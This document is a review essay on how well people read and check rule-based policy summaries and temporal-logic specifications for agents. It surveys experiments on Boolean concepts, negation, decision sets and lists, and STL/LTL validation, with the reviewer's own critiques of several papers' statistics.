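For the Boolean concepts, the researchers simulated a learner that prefers short rules and gave it one language at a time. They tuned each simulation to people's answers on one sequence of objects, then tested how well it predicted answers on another. In the table, a score closer to zero is better.

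| Language | Score | Variation in answers explained |
|---|---|---|
| "And", "or", "not", "implies", "if and only if" | −16,297 | 88% |
| CNF | −16,332 | 89% |
| DNF | −16,344 | 89% |
| "And", "or", "not" in any combination | −16,427 | 87% |
| Only "not both" | −16,816 | 84% |
| Only "neither" | −16,860 | 85% |
| Single features, no connectives | −31,671 | 54% |

CNF and DNF did almost equally well. The order of the leading languages changed when the researchers repeated the analysis, and a statistical test found no difference between the top language and CNF, DNF or free combinations of "and", "or" and "not". These data therefore equally support lists of requirements and lists of alternatives. The evidence is clearer against the languages built on "not both" alone or "neither" alone, which can express every Boolean rule but did significantly worse than the best language. A simulated learner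 with no preference for short rules did much worse still, so Feldman seems to have been right that simplicity matters, even if his measure of it was too narrow.

Piantadosi and colleagues again found "circle and blue" easier than "circle or blue". They also found "blue or green" easier than "circle or blue", perhaps because people can attend to colour alone. If this carries over to policy summaries, a clause such as "the signal is low or medium" should be easier than one that joins two unrelated measurements with "or", although both have the same logical form.

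### Learning a rule and reading it

Some of these effects may come from the learning task itself. "Circle and blue" fits fewer objects than "circle or blue", so each positive example may give a learner more information about the rule, as Piantadosi and colleagues note. Someone who can see the formula doesn't need examples, so they don't get this benefit.

Memory also matters less to the reader of a policy summary than it did to Feldman's participants, who had seconds to study up to 16 amoebas and then could no longer see them, so they needed a short rule that they could remember. A policy summary stays on the page. Being able to reread a formula may be why larger formulas slowed the participants in the 2019 experiment without making them less accurate. Memory may matter again in a property check, if the reader has to combine several terms or clauses.

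The theory of mental models makes a prediction about reading, which Goodwin and Johnson-Laird tested with descriptions such as "It's red and it's square, or else it's red." Most participants wrongly thought that a red square fits this description. "Or else" means that exactly one of the two parts is true, and a red square makes both true. According to the theory, people picture the case in which each part is true but forget that the other part must then be false. Ignoring the other parts causes no errors in an ordinary DNF, where one true term is enough.

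### The cost of "not"

Experiments on negation are more like checking a policy summary, because people usually have the statement in front of them. In 1959 the psychologist Peter Wason had people complete sentences about simple coloured displays, and they took longer over negative sentences than affirmative ones. In 1972 Clark and Chase timed people judging whether a sentence such as "Star isn't above plus" was true of a picture, according to the abstract that Psychology Software Tools supplies with its version of the task.

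Negation also reverses whether true or false statements are easier to verify. *The negations of conjunctions, conditionals, and disjunctions* (Khemlani, Orenes and Johnson-Laird, 2014) cites a 1963 study by Wason and Jones in which true affirmative statements were easier to verify than false ones, while true negative statements were harder than false ones. One explanation is that people first judge the statement without the "not" and then reverse the answer. If a picture shows a plus above a star, "the star isn't above the plus" is true, but the reader has to notice that "the star is above the plus" doesn't match the picture and then change "false" to "true". If the star is on top, the statement without the "not" matches the picture, and the reader only has to reverse the answer. People don't always judge negative statements this way, and context affects whether they do.

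In the merging rule, every merge requires ¬L, "there is no car to my left", to be true. A true negative statement is harder than a false one, but an author can avoid it without changing the form of the rule by defining the predicate as "the left lane is free" instead.

### "Not both" and "neither"

By De Morgan's laws, denying "A and B" gives "not A or not B", and denying "A or B" gives "not A and not B". Khemlani and colleagues tested whether people without training in logic can follow such denials. They told 22 participants that Bob had affirmed or denied a statement, for example that he wore a yellow shirt and blue pants on Monday. Participants then selected all the combinations of clothes that were possible if Bob was right.

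| What Bob said | Possible combinations | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed "A and B" | 1 | 86% |
| Affirmed "A or B" | 3, or 2 if "or" excludes "both" | 68% |
| Denied "A or B" | 1 | 86% |
| Denied "A and B" | 3 | 18% |

People understand "A and B" more easily than "A or B", but they find "not (A and B)" much harder than "not (A or B)". This is because "A and B" and "not (A or B)" each leave only one possibility, while the other two leave more. Given sentences such as "Bob denied that he wore a yellow shirt and he wore blue ...", 45% of participants selected only the combination in which Bob wore neither, although the denial would also be true if he wore just one. These sentences were ambiguous, because they could also mean that Bob did wear the blue pants, but that reading doesn't explain why participants selected "neither".

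In a second experiment, 21 people wrote their own denials. They correctly denied 67% of the "or" statements and none of the "and" statements. For "Mary likes espresso and she enjoys biscotti", they usually answered that she likes neither.

These results contradict a theory by the psychologist Lance Rips, in which people apply formal rules of inference. In his theory, denying "A and B" takes one rule, while denying "A or B" takes two rules and a further step to join the results, so denying "A or B" should be harder. Macbeth, Crivello and colleagues also found support for the rival theory, mental models, using response times in *Chronometrical Evidence Supports the Model Theory of Negation*. But *Mental logic and the denials of conjunctions and disjunctions* argues that a theory of mental rules can account for the 2014 results on "and" and "or" too. The dispute is about the mechanism behind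 the errors, and someone writing a policy summary can take the errors seriously without settling it.

Participants in the 2019 experiment complained about "none of" but hardly ever about "not both of". This may be because they only had to evaluate one given state, and a single false statement is enough to make "not both" true. Khemlani and colleagues instead asked for every state that fits, which is closer to a property check.

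"Or" and "if" can mislead people even without a "not". Of the people who read "A or B", 59% took it to exclude "both" and 9% took it to include "both". Someone who reads the merging rule's original DNF as excluding "both" will conclude that the car stays in its lane when there are cars both in front and to the right, since both terms are then true. Booth and colleagues prevented this mistake by writing "one or both of". When Bob affirmed "if A then B", 45% of participants selected the three combinations that logic allows, 27% treated the sentence as "A and B", and 18% read "if" as "if and only if".

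Misreading "not both" as "neither" is particularly risky in a safety check because it can make an agent look more cautious than it is. Suppose a summary states that the car merges left exactly when "there is a car to my left" and "my exit is next" are not both true. A reader who takes this to mean "neither" will conclude that the car never merges into an occupied lane, when in fact it does so whenever its exit isn't next. An inspector who made this mistake would approve a dangerous rule. Rewriting the condition as a CNF clause, "there is no car to my left, or my exit is not next, or both", removes the negated group but introduces an "or" between two negative statements. Khemlani and colleagues didn't test whether people find that version easier.

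## Experiments that vary the length and structure of a rule set

A policy summary usually has several rules, so besides wording each one, its author must decide how many lines to use, whether to name a recurring condition, and whether the rules apply in a fixed order. Researchers at Harvard and Google tested the first two choices by changing one feature of a rule set at a time.

### Recipes and medicines for aliens

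*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) used decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules. The rules described what an alien likes to eat in various settings, or which drugs treat its symptoms. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens, so they had to rely on the rules. Each question involved a new alien.

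The participant sees a set of rules, observations about an alien and a suggested meal, and decides whether the meal suits the alien. In one question, the alien is coughing on a weekend. One line of the rules defines a new word, "windy", for an alien that is checking the news or coughing. Another line applies when the alien is windy on a weekend, and a meal of fruit and grains satisfies it.

Narayanan and colleagues call this task verification, but it checks only a single case. The reader is given one state and a proposed output, and works out whether that output is consistent with the rules. A passenger does the same when told that the car is about to merge left.

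Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, then ran a larger version with three tasks:

- Simulation: choose a recommendation that suits the alien, given the observations.
- Verification: decide whether a given recommendation suits the alien, as in 2018.
- Counterfactual: decide whether the answer to the verification question would change if one observation were different.

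Simulation is also a single-case check, and the counterfactual task combines two of them. Lage and colleagues compare the counterfactual task to checking whether a model would treat someone differently if they were of another race. One such comparison can reveal unfairness, but only a property check could rule it out.

Both teams recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and excluded those who failed the practice questions. That left 452 of 600 people in 2018 and 367 of 900 in 2019. Some who failed were probably rushing to get paid, but Lage and colleagues also think the tasks were hard for laypeople. The results therefore come from people who could already handle rules of this kind.

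The table shows how many seconds each change added to the response time for correct answers. The 2019 figures combine all three tasks. An asterisk marks effects that were not significant after correction for the number of tests.

| Change | Recipes, 2018 | Medicines, 2018 | Recipes, 2019 | Medicines, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0* | 1.2 |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.3* | 1.7* | 1.6* | 2.4 |
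| One more defined concept, named or not | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of the observed conditions | 2.4 | 2.1* | 0.9* | 1.9* |

(Lage and colleagues write that lines and terms had significant effects only for recipes, but according to their own table it was only for medicines.)

In the 2019 experiments, which used rule sets of 2, 5 or 10 lines, each extra line made the task only slightly harder. A longer report on the same experiments, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), gives a likely reason. Each observed condition appeared three times regardless of the number of lines, and the conditions were in blue, so participants could skip lines that didn't mention what they had observed. An inspector who wants to know whether an agent ever does something dangerous can't skip lines like this, so these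 figures probably understate how much harder extra lines make a property check.

The "terms" in the table belong to the recommendation, such as "vegetables or spices", not to the conditions. A rule for a driving agent normally recommends a single action, so this result has little bearing on policy summaries. Lage and colleagues also varied the number of "ands" and "ors" in pilot studies and found no significant difference between their effects.

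None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy in 2019. In the 2018 experiments, Narayanan and colleagues report that each extra line changed accuracy by −0.017 for medicines and −0.012 for recipes, and that only the first effect was significant. They describe these numbers as logistic regression weights, which would make the effects negligible. But with fewer than 1,100 answers per experiment, logistic regression weights this small couldn't have had such small p-values. The numbers fit an ordinary linear regression, in which −0.017 means a drop of 1.7 percentage points per line. Going from 2 lines to 10 would then lower accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Booth and colleagues detected no such effect of formula size.

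### Predicting, checking and changing a case

In the 2019 experiments, verification took 4 to 16 seconds longer than simulation. This is surprising because checking a proposed answer should be no harder than finding one. Participants may have needed the extra time to look up which categories the suggested foods or drugs belonged to. They were also somewhat more accurate at verification, but a yes-or-no question is easier to guess correctly.

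Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions and produced more errors. For someone who gets 90% of simulation questions right, the regression weights imply an accuracy of 62% to 86% on counterfactual questions. Some of this drop comes from having to judge two cases. If each judgement is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, the comparison is right 82% of the time.

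Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, also found that people struggle with changes. They had 340 people predict how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms by six attributes. A decision tree, a set of weights or a mixture of the two explained the network. Participants were less accurate when they had to change one attribute so that the network would give the other answer, which requires finding a suitable case instead of judging a given one.

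Neither kind of explanation was better throughout. Weights helped most with wines, where the attributes had roughly additive effects, and trees helped most with mushrooms, where they didn't. But people found the tree's rules harder to recall than to read, and they predicted less accurately from memory. Bin Rawshan and colleagues found no such drop with weights. A passenger who reads a policy summary before setting off and tries to apply it on the road also has to work from memory. Some of the wrong predictions may have come from the tree itself rather than from misreading it, because the tree only approximated the network.

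### What a definition costs

In all four experiments across the two alien studies, people were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules repeated a condition in full than when they used a defined name for it. For example, the named version had one line defining "checking the news or coughing" as "windy", and the rules used that word. The unnamed version repeated the whole condition in the rules. Both teams had expected names to save time.

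The highway driver shows what a reader has to do in each case. Here is a rule set without a definition:

- If there is a car in front or to the right, and the left lane is free, merge left.
- If there is a car in front or to the right, and there is a car to the left, slow down.
- If there is no car in front and no car to the right, speed up.

The same rules are slightly shorter with one:

- The driver is "pressed" if there is a car in front or to the right.
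- If pressed and the left lane is free, merge left.
- If pressed and there is a car to the left, slow down.
- If not pressed, speed up.

The first version has eight conditions and the second has seven, counting those in the definition. Suppose the left lane is free, the road ahead is empty and another car is to the right. With the first version, the reader can confirm from one line that the car merges left. With the second, the reader has to find the line for "pressed", work out that it applies, remember that and return to the rule.

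Naming a concept shortens a text only if the concept is long enough or recurs often enough. A concept with k conditions that occurs m times takes up mk conditions without a name and k + m with one, counting each use of the name as one condition. Both totals are four when k and m are two. The "windy" concept has two conditions, and Lage and colleagues used each named concept twice. If their other concepts were about the same size, naming them saved no conditions and added a line for each. The experiments therefore show that definitions take effort to use, but not whether people read a text more slowly when definitions make it much shorter.

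The extra lines explain part of the slowdown. The questions had three concepts on average, so naming them added three lines. Those lines would account for 10 or 11 of the 12 to 15 extra seconds at the 2018 rate of 3.3 to 3.8 seconds per line, but only 3 or 4 of the 8 to 13 extra seconds at the 2019 rate. The rest may be time spent going back and forth, especially since participants needed every definition to reach the answer. Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions make the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones.

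For some rules, definitions save so much text that the few seconds spent looking up each one hardly matter. The DNF for the ten-switch hallway light, for example, has 5,120 literals. We could instead define "odd after two" as exactly one of the first two switches being up, "odd after three" as exactly one of "odd after two" and "the third switch is up" being true, and so on. Nine such definitions have 36 literals in total. A decision diagram saves space in a similar way, by using arrows to a shared part instead of naming it.

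The names in the experiments were also unhelpful. "Windy" has no obvious connection to checking the news, and its ordinary meaning may even confuse readers. A name like "boxed in" describes its own condition, so a driver might not need to look it up. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues, in which recognisable concepts sometimes made people faster, and they recommend testing familiar names. But familiar names can also mislead, since a reader who trusts the everyday meaning of "boxed in" may never notice that the summary's definition leaves out the space behind the car.

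Definitions might also help with property checks, which neither team tested. To see whether the driver ever merges into an occupied lane, the inspector can ignore the meaning of "pressed", because the only rule for merging requires a free left lane. The named version also makes it obvious that the rules cover every state, because the driver is either pressed with the left lane free, pressed with it occupied, or not pressed. In the unnamed version, the inspector first has to notice that the third rule's condition is the opposite of "a car in front or to the right".

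### Rules that depend on their order

The rules in a decision set stand alone, but those in a decision list apply in order, and the first match determines the answer. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, print a list that a computer learned from medical records:

1. If the patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is at least 50, lung cancer.
2. Else if at risk of depression, depression.
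3. Else if body mass index is at least 0.2 and age at least 60, diabetes.
4. Else if the patient has headaches and dizziness, depression.
5. Else if doctor visits are at least 0.3, diabetes.

(The list continues with one more rule and a default. Some of the measurements are on a rescaled range.)

The fifth rule, about diabetes, has only one condition of its own, which is enough doctor visits, but it applies only to patients whom the first four rules have missed. Its full condition is therefore that the patient has enough doctor visits and is not a smoker aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, not at risk of depression, not both heavy and at least 60, and not suffering from both headaches and dizziness. That is nine conditions instead of one. Three of the four "nots" apply to a whole group of conditions, a "not both" wording that people often misread. Written as a DNF, this rule could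 need up to 12 terms.

The word "else" therefore shortens a text by leaving out conditions that the reader has to remember. Someone who only wants the diagnosis for one patient doesn't need these conditions, because they can go down the list and stop at the first match. But someone who wants to know which patients are diagnosed with diabetes has to reconstruct them.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the second kind of reading on 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a decision set or a decision list and answered ten true-or-false questions. In a typical question, students read a few facts about a patient, such as a respiratory illness and smoking, and judged whether they could be "absolutely sure" that the patient had lung cancer. This is a property check, because the answer is yes only if every patient with those features gets that diagnosis. The students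 also described in their own words which patients the model assigned to each of two diseases.

| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions correct | 97% | 82% |
| Time per question | 28 s | 36 s |
| Descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 s | 397 s |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

With both models, students usually described a disease as a collection of separate conditions, which is correct for a set but not for a list. One of their most common mistakes with lists was leaving out the negations that come from earlier rules. The shortening itself caused errors, so this study is better evidence than the alien studies are that a short text can be hard to check. The times and word counts for lists are less certain, because only 17% of the descriptions were correct, probably fewer than ten.

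The set and the list in the experiment also made different predictions, because each came from its own learning program. The program for sets was designed to find short rules with little overlap, while the list left out two rare blood cancers. Some of the difference in scores may therefore come from the rules' content rather than their order. Converting one list into an equivalent set would be a fairer test, but the set could be much longer, as the 12 terms for the fifth rule suggest.

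Rules in a set can conflict, a weakness the scores may not reflect. In the paper's example set, one rule predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and another predicts depression for people at risk of it who have had it before. If a patient matches both, the software uses whichever rule did better on the training data, but the printed rules don't show which one did. A careful student therefore couldn't be "absolutely sure" of lung cancer from the first rule alone. If the answer key treated each rule as decisive, students were rewarded for ignoring such conflicts. Across the paper's three data sets, the software needed a tie-break or the default answer for 14% to 22% of cases. In a rule list, every case has exactly one answer, which the reader can determine from the printed rules.

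Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore designed their program to avoid overlap. Lage and colleagues doubt that avoiding it is worth much effort, since repeated conditions hardly slowed their participants. But they treat repetition and overlap as equivalent, and the two are different. The rules "car to the left and car in front" and "car to the left and no car in front" repeat both predicates but never overlap, while "car to the left" and "car in front" repeat nothing but overlap whenever both cars are there. The alien experiments show that repetition hardly slows readers on single cases, but they don't show that readers can cope with overlapping rules that recommend different actions.

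### Convincing rules

The results so far concern whether shorter rule sets are easier or harder to read correctly. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* distinguishes this from whether people find a rule convincing. It calls a model more comprehensible if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if they are more likely to accept it. Comprehensibility in this sense is accuracy at single-case checks. Plausibility is closer to validation, but someone can accept a rule without checking anything.

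The paper reports nearly 3,000 judgements by 390 people in five online experiments. The one that tested length most directly collected 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules of similar scope. In one pair, a mushroom was edible under the first rule if it smells of anise, and under the second if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and a brown spore print. Participants said which rule was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. In the table, a positive correlation means they favoured longer rules.

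| Subject | Judgements | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Edible and poisonous mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 |
| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 |
| Traffic deaths by country | 408 | 0.05 |
| Film ratings | 160 | −0.01 |

Only the first two correlations were significant, and the mushroom result comes from just ten pairs of rules. People never clearly preferred short rules. This is consistent with the evidence that longer models take more time to use, because participants didn't have to apply the rules. The questions also had no correct answers, so preferring longer rules wasn't a mistake.

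One possible explanation is that extra conditions give a fuller picture. "It has a trunk" is enough to identify an elephant, but mentioning the tusks, big ears and thick grey skin as well makes the description more recognisable. An owner validating a policy summary might likewise recognise a situation more easily from a fuller description, even if some of the conditions don't affect what the agent does.

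Another possibility is that people misunderstand "and". In everyday English, "friends and colleagues" usually includes friends who aren't colleagues, so people may think that adding a condition to a rule makes it cover more cases, when it actually covers fewer. When the researchers screened a second group of participants with questions about this, the preference for longer rules was no longer significant for cities, and for mushrooms the correlation fell to 0.28. Someone who misreads "and" in a merging rule will think the car merges more often than it does.

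Participants in *How Simple Can It Get?* understood all four forms well but rated the three simplified rules as easier than the original formula. The simplified rules predicted less accurately than the formula, though the directional rule lost less accuracy than the point scores.

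## Asking people whether a temporal-logic specification is safe

In the experiments so far, readers could apply every rule to a single state or case. But many requirements concern an agent's behavior over time. For example, a robot should reach its charger before its battery runs out, or keep its distance from people for the whole journey. Temporal logic can express such requirements because it adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". A formula in temporal logic, called a specification, determines which trajectories, or sequences of states, the agent may follow, though it needn't fix the agent's action in each state. To approve a specification, a reader has to consider every trajectory it permits. Researchers at MIT have tested twice whether people can do this, and people made many mistakes both times.

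### "Always" and "eventually"

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes measurements that change over time, such as a robot's position. Its operators include G, short for "globally" and usually read as "always", and F, short for "finally" and usually read as "eventually". Each comes with a time range:

- G[0,20] p means that p holds at every step from 0 to 20.
- F[0,30] p means that p holds at one or more steps from 0 to 30.

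Consider a robot on a grid that wins a game if it reaches a goal within 30 steps without ever coming within one square of a guard, who stands still. Hurley and colleagues used a game much like this one. Here is a small specification for the robot:

F[0,30](at the goal) ∧ G[0,20](more than one square from the guard)

Suppose the guard stands near the goal, but a safe 12-step route leads past him to it. A robot that takes this route and stays at the goal satisfies both parts of the specification and wins. But the robot could also wait two squares from the guard until step 20, move next to him at step 21 and reach the goal at step 26. The robot then loses, although this trajectory also satisfies the specification because the "always" part ends at step 20, so satisfying the specification doesn't guarantee a win.

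A reader who pictures only the first trajectory will approve the specification. That trajectory shows that the robot can win while following it, but the reader needs to know whether the robot could also follow it and lose. If the robot can move in four directions or stay put, it has 5³⁰ ways to spend 30 steps, which is more than 900 billion billion.

Over a fixed number of steps, "eventually" is a long "or" and "always" is a long "and". The small specification therefore abbreviates a CNF with 22 clauses. One clause has 31 literals (at the goal at step 0, or at step 1, and so on), and the other 21 have one literal each. Nesting the operators makes the full version grow faster. For example, "at every step from 0 to 20, p will hold within five steps" stands for 21 clauses of six literals each. Temporal logic is thus another way to shorten a text without reducing the number of cases a reader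 may have to think through. The reader also has to combine the formula with a map and the rules of movement, which aren't in the formula.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

Researchers often describe temporal-logic specifications as interpretable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined "temporal logic" with words such as "interpretable", and found 25 that claimed people could understand such specifications. Three of the 25 cited social-science research in support of their method, but none used that research in its algorithm, and none tested the claim on anyone besides its authors. A single search can miss relevant studies, but researchers evidently based the claim more on assumption than on evidence.

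They then tested it themselves with 62 adults from a pool of public volunteers and from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems. After an introduction and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 cases out of a possible 60. A case paired a map for a game of capture the flag with a specification for the blue team, which had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red team. The red players never moved, and some maps had none. Participants chose between three answers:

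- The specification is valid, because every trajectory it permits wins.
- It is invalid, because no trajectory can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because it permits trajectories that lose.

Each specification appeared as the raw formula, a decision tree, or English text with one condition per line and nested parts indented, much like the lists in the 2019 experiment. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting. Participants earned money for each correct answer.

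On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This is better than the 33% expected from choosing at random between the three answers. But half of the specifications were valid, so participants would have done slightly better, at about 50%, by answering "valid" every time. They got no credit for rightly rejecting a specification if they chose the wrong reason, but even with such strict scoring, 45% is far too low for a safety check.

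Participants also tended to make the more dangerous error, judging a specification valid when it permitted a loss. They gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones when a specification was valid, and significantly more wrong answers than right ones when it permitted a loss. The second effect was larger. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that participants may have looked for one winning trajectory and stopped there. That would explain the pattern well, although the experiment didn't record which trajectories participants considered. Participants may also have expected most specifications to be valid, because the game was new to them and they didn't know how often such specifications fail.

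People more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and not significantly less so when they were wrong, though with so few people the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The other 49 were significantly more confident when they were right, but only by about an eighth of a standard deviation. A supervisor deciding whether to trust an approval could therefore learn almost nothing from the inspector's confidence. In the 2019 experiment, by contrast, confidence and accuracy were correlated.

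Neither the format nor the complexity of a specification had a significant effect on accuracy. If the 1,860 answers were independent and evenly split among the formats, the margin of error for a difference between two formats is between five and six percentage points. The experiment could have missed a small benefit of English text or trees, but probably not a large one. Participants still tended to prefer the text. Since the text contained no symbols, unfamiliar notation can't fully explain the low scores.

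Errors rose slightly with the length and nesting of the rule sets, but the study covered only a narrow range of complexity. Siu told MIT News that the rule sets were "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system". He also acknowledged that even people who work on formal methods have little training in this kind of check. They normally have a computer search for violations of a requirement.

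### Asking for examples first

If people approve a specification after imagining one trajectory, making them explore more trajectories might help. Hurley and colleagues tested this with 55 people, using the game of reaching a goal within 30 steps. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. All were raw formulas of 43 to 97 symbols, longer than those in the earlier experiment. The researchers left out an English version because earlier studies had found that people reading specifications in English use everyday habits of reasoning instead of logic.

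A control group just answered the questions. The other two groups first had to draw trajectories on the map, either three winning trajectories that satisfied the specification before answering "valid", or one losing trajectory that satisfied it before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, software checked each trajectory and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct | Average time |
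|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did significantly better than chance (50%), but they didn't differ significantly from one another. Drawing examples almost doubled the time taken and improved performance only slightly, if at all.

The paper reports F(2, 42) = 0.0804 with p = 0.453, which is an error, because an F of 0.0804 would give a p-value of about 0.92. An F of 0.804 would give about 0.45, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. The 42 degrees of freedom also imply 45 participants, but the paper's counts leave 43 after excluding four who thought aloud during the task and eight who seemed to give up. The rounded averages and standard deviations for those 43 give an F of about 0.4 and a p-value of about 0.66, and none of these p-values is close to significant.

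However, the groups were small, with 13 to 15 people each after the exclusions. The five-point difference between the control and feedback groups has a margin of error of about 11 points. Drawing examples could therefore improve accuracy by ten points or more without showing up in this experiment. The experiment also lasted only one session, whereas most research showing strong benefits from this style of teaching covers a semester or longer.

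The design may also explain why the examples helped so little. Three winning trajectories don't rule out a losing one, so participants who were about to approve an unsafe specification could draw them, meet the software's requirement and feel reassured.

The drawings from the group without feedback fit this explanation. About a third of their trajectories broke the specification. Correct answers were more likely than wrong ones to come with trajectories that satisfied the specification when it was valid, but less likely when it was invalid. Participants who mistakenly approved a specification had often understood it well enough to draw trajectories it permits. Some who correctly rejected one did so for a wrong reason, because they relied on a losing trajectory that it forbids.

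One participant had a better method. They imagined a "suicidal" robot trying to get caught and, if it couldn't, checked whether it could still fail to reach the goal in time. Someone who searches for a loss this way can't mistake a winning trajectory for proof that the specification is safe. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, testing people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers, or having software generate trajectories that barely satisfy a specification.

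The bias towards approval didn't reappear in this experiment, as whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy. For the two groups that drew examples, this could be because approval took more work, requiring three trajectories where rejection required one, but that can't explain the result in the control group. The bias therefore needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as a general fact about readers of specifications.

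We can't conclude that people improved from 45% in 2023 to 65% in 2024, because the earlier experiment had three possible answers and the later one had two. If people knew some of the answers and guessed the rest at random, they knew about 18% of the answers in 2023 and 30% in 2024. This correction is crude, because people who lean towards "valid" don't guess at random. The later experiment also dropped participants who gave up, which probably raised its average.

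### Misunderstood operators

Some errors may come from misreading the operators rather than overlooking trajectories. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied such misreadings in *Little Tricky Logic*, using linear temporal logic (LTL), which has "always" and "eventually" without time ranges, as well as "next" and "until". Two of them had attended a talk where a roboticist made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

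The participants were students from a logic course, tested over several years, and 29 researchers who had come across linear temporal logic (LTL) before. Most questions concerned a panel with red, green and blue lights. When describing a formula in English, the students were wrong 23% or 24% of the time, depending on the year, and the researchers 15%. When writing a formula for an English sentence, the students were wrong 47% of the time in both years and the researchers 28%.

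The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". Readers make the matching mistake when they assume an "always" that isn't there. For example, many participants took "if red is on, it will be on three steps from now" to apply at all times, when it applies only to the first moment. This mistake could lead a reader to approve an unsafe specification. Suppose a specification for the highway driver contains "if the car is merging left, there is no car to the left" without an "always" in front. It rules out a bad merge only at the first moment of the drive, but a reader who assumes the "always" will think it rules out bad merges throughout the drive.

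Students also misread "until". *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "no cookie until the homework is done". A child who never does the homework and never gets a cookie has followed this rule in everyday English but broken it in LTL, where "until" also requires the homework to be finished at some point. Half of the students in one year and nine of the 11 in another overlooked this requirement when they described formulas in English.

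Greenman, Prasad and colleagues collected over 3,000 more responses in a follow-up, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*. Participants again decided whether a single given trajectory satisfied a formula, described formulas and wrote them. The table shows how often they were wrong.

| Group | Checking one trajectory | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
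| Students of a course on autonomous agents, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| Students of the same course, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| Attendees of a research symposium on temporal logic | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| Beginners, before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| Beginners, after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The questions differed between groups, so comparing tasks within a row makes more sense than comparing groups within a column. In every group, checking one trajectory was the easiest of these tasks and writing a formula the hardest. Even beginners could usually tell whether a single trajectory satisfied a formula, though they made some odd mistakes. In their slides, Greenman and colleagues show a reader who says a trajectory violates "eventually red and eventually green" because green comes on before red. The formula doesn't specify an order, but the word "and" can suggest one in English.

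Errors in writing formulas also limit how much a computer can help an owner who can't judge a whole specification. The owner could write each requirement as a formula and have the computer check the specification against it. But if even people who attend a symposium on the subject get a third of the formulas wrong, the computer will often check the wrong requirement.

Siu and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 data, separating trajectories that satisfied the formula from those that didn't, to see whether those participants also leaned towards saying yes. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every group for trajectories that satisfied the formula, and in all but one group for trajectories that violated it. Another group of participants also found the violating trajectories harder. Siu and colleagues see a parallel to the bias in their own experiment.

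Despite the suggestive parallel, the cause may be different. Participants in the 2022 study judged one trajectory at a time, so their errors can't have come from stopping at the first winning one. Misunderstanding "until" is a plausible alternative. Someone who forgets that the homework must get done will accept trajectories that break the formula but won't reject any that satisfy it. This misunderstanding accounts for 40 of the 82 errors that Greenman and colleagues classified in this task. A few questions about "until" could therefore produce the pattern without any general tendency to say yes.

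### A notation in layers

The format made no measurable difference in the capture-the-flag experiment, but a different notation helped in a study by Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*. They split a long LTL formula into short ones on several levels. Suppose a robot must first move item a to its place, then items b and c in either order. The usual "flat" formula is

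F(pick a ∧ F(place a ∧ F(pick b ∧ F place b) ∧ F(pick c ∧ F place c)))

The layered version gives each subtask a name:

- Whole task: F(A ∧ F B ∧ F C)
- A: F(pick a ∧ F place a)
- B: F(pick b ∧ F place b)
- C: F(pick c ∧ F place c)

The top line of a layered formula shows the order of the subtasks, and the reader can look up the details separately. Luo and Liu recruited 25 people with a background in science or engineering and gave them four tasks in both flat and layered notation. For each formula, participants chose the matching instruction from four English texts. They were right 65.0% of the time with flat formulas and 86.3% with layered ones, and their average time was 78.3 seconds with flat formulas and 47.1 with layered ones.

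These figures come from 20 of the 25 participants, because Luo and Liu excluded the other five for low scores on these same questions. The exclusion must have raised the averages, and it may have widened or narrowed the gap between the notations. Still, the remaining participants got 52 of 80 answers right with one notation and 69 of 80 with the other, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

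Defined names slowed people down in the experiments with rules about aliens, but those names probably stood for short conditions that readers had to look up to reach an answer. Here each name stands for a whole subtask, and all the subtasks have the same pattern, so a reader who understands one understands them all.

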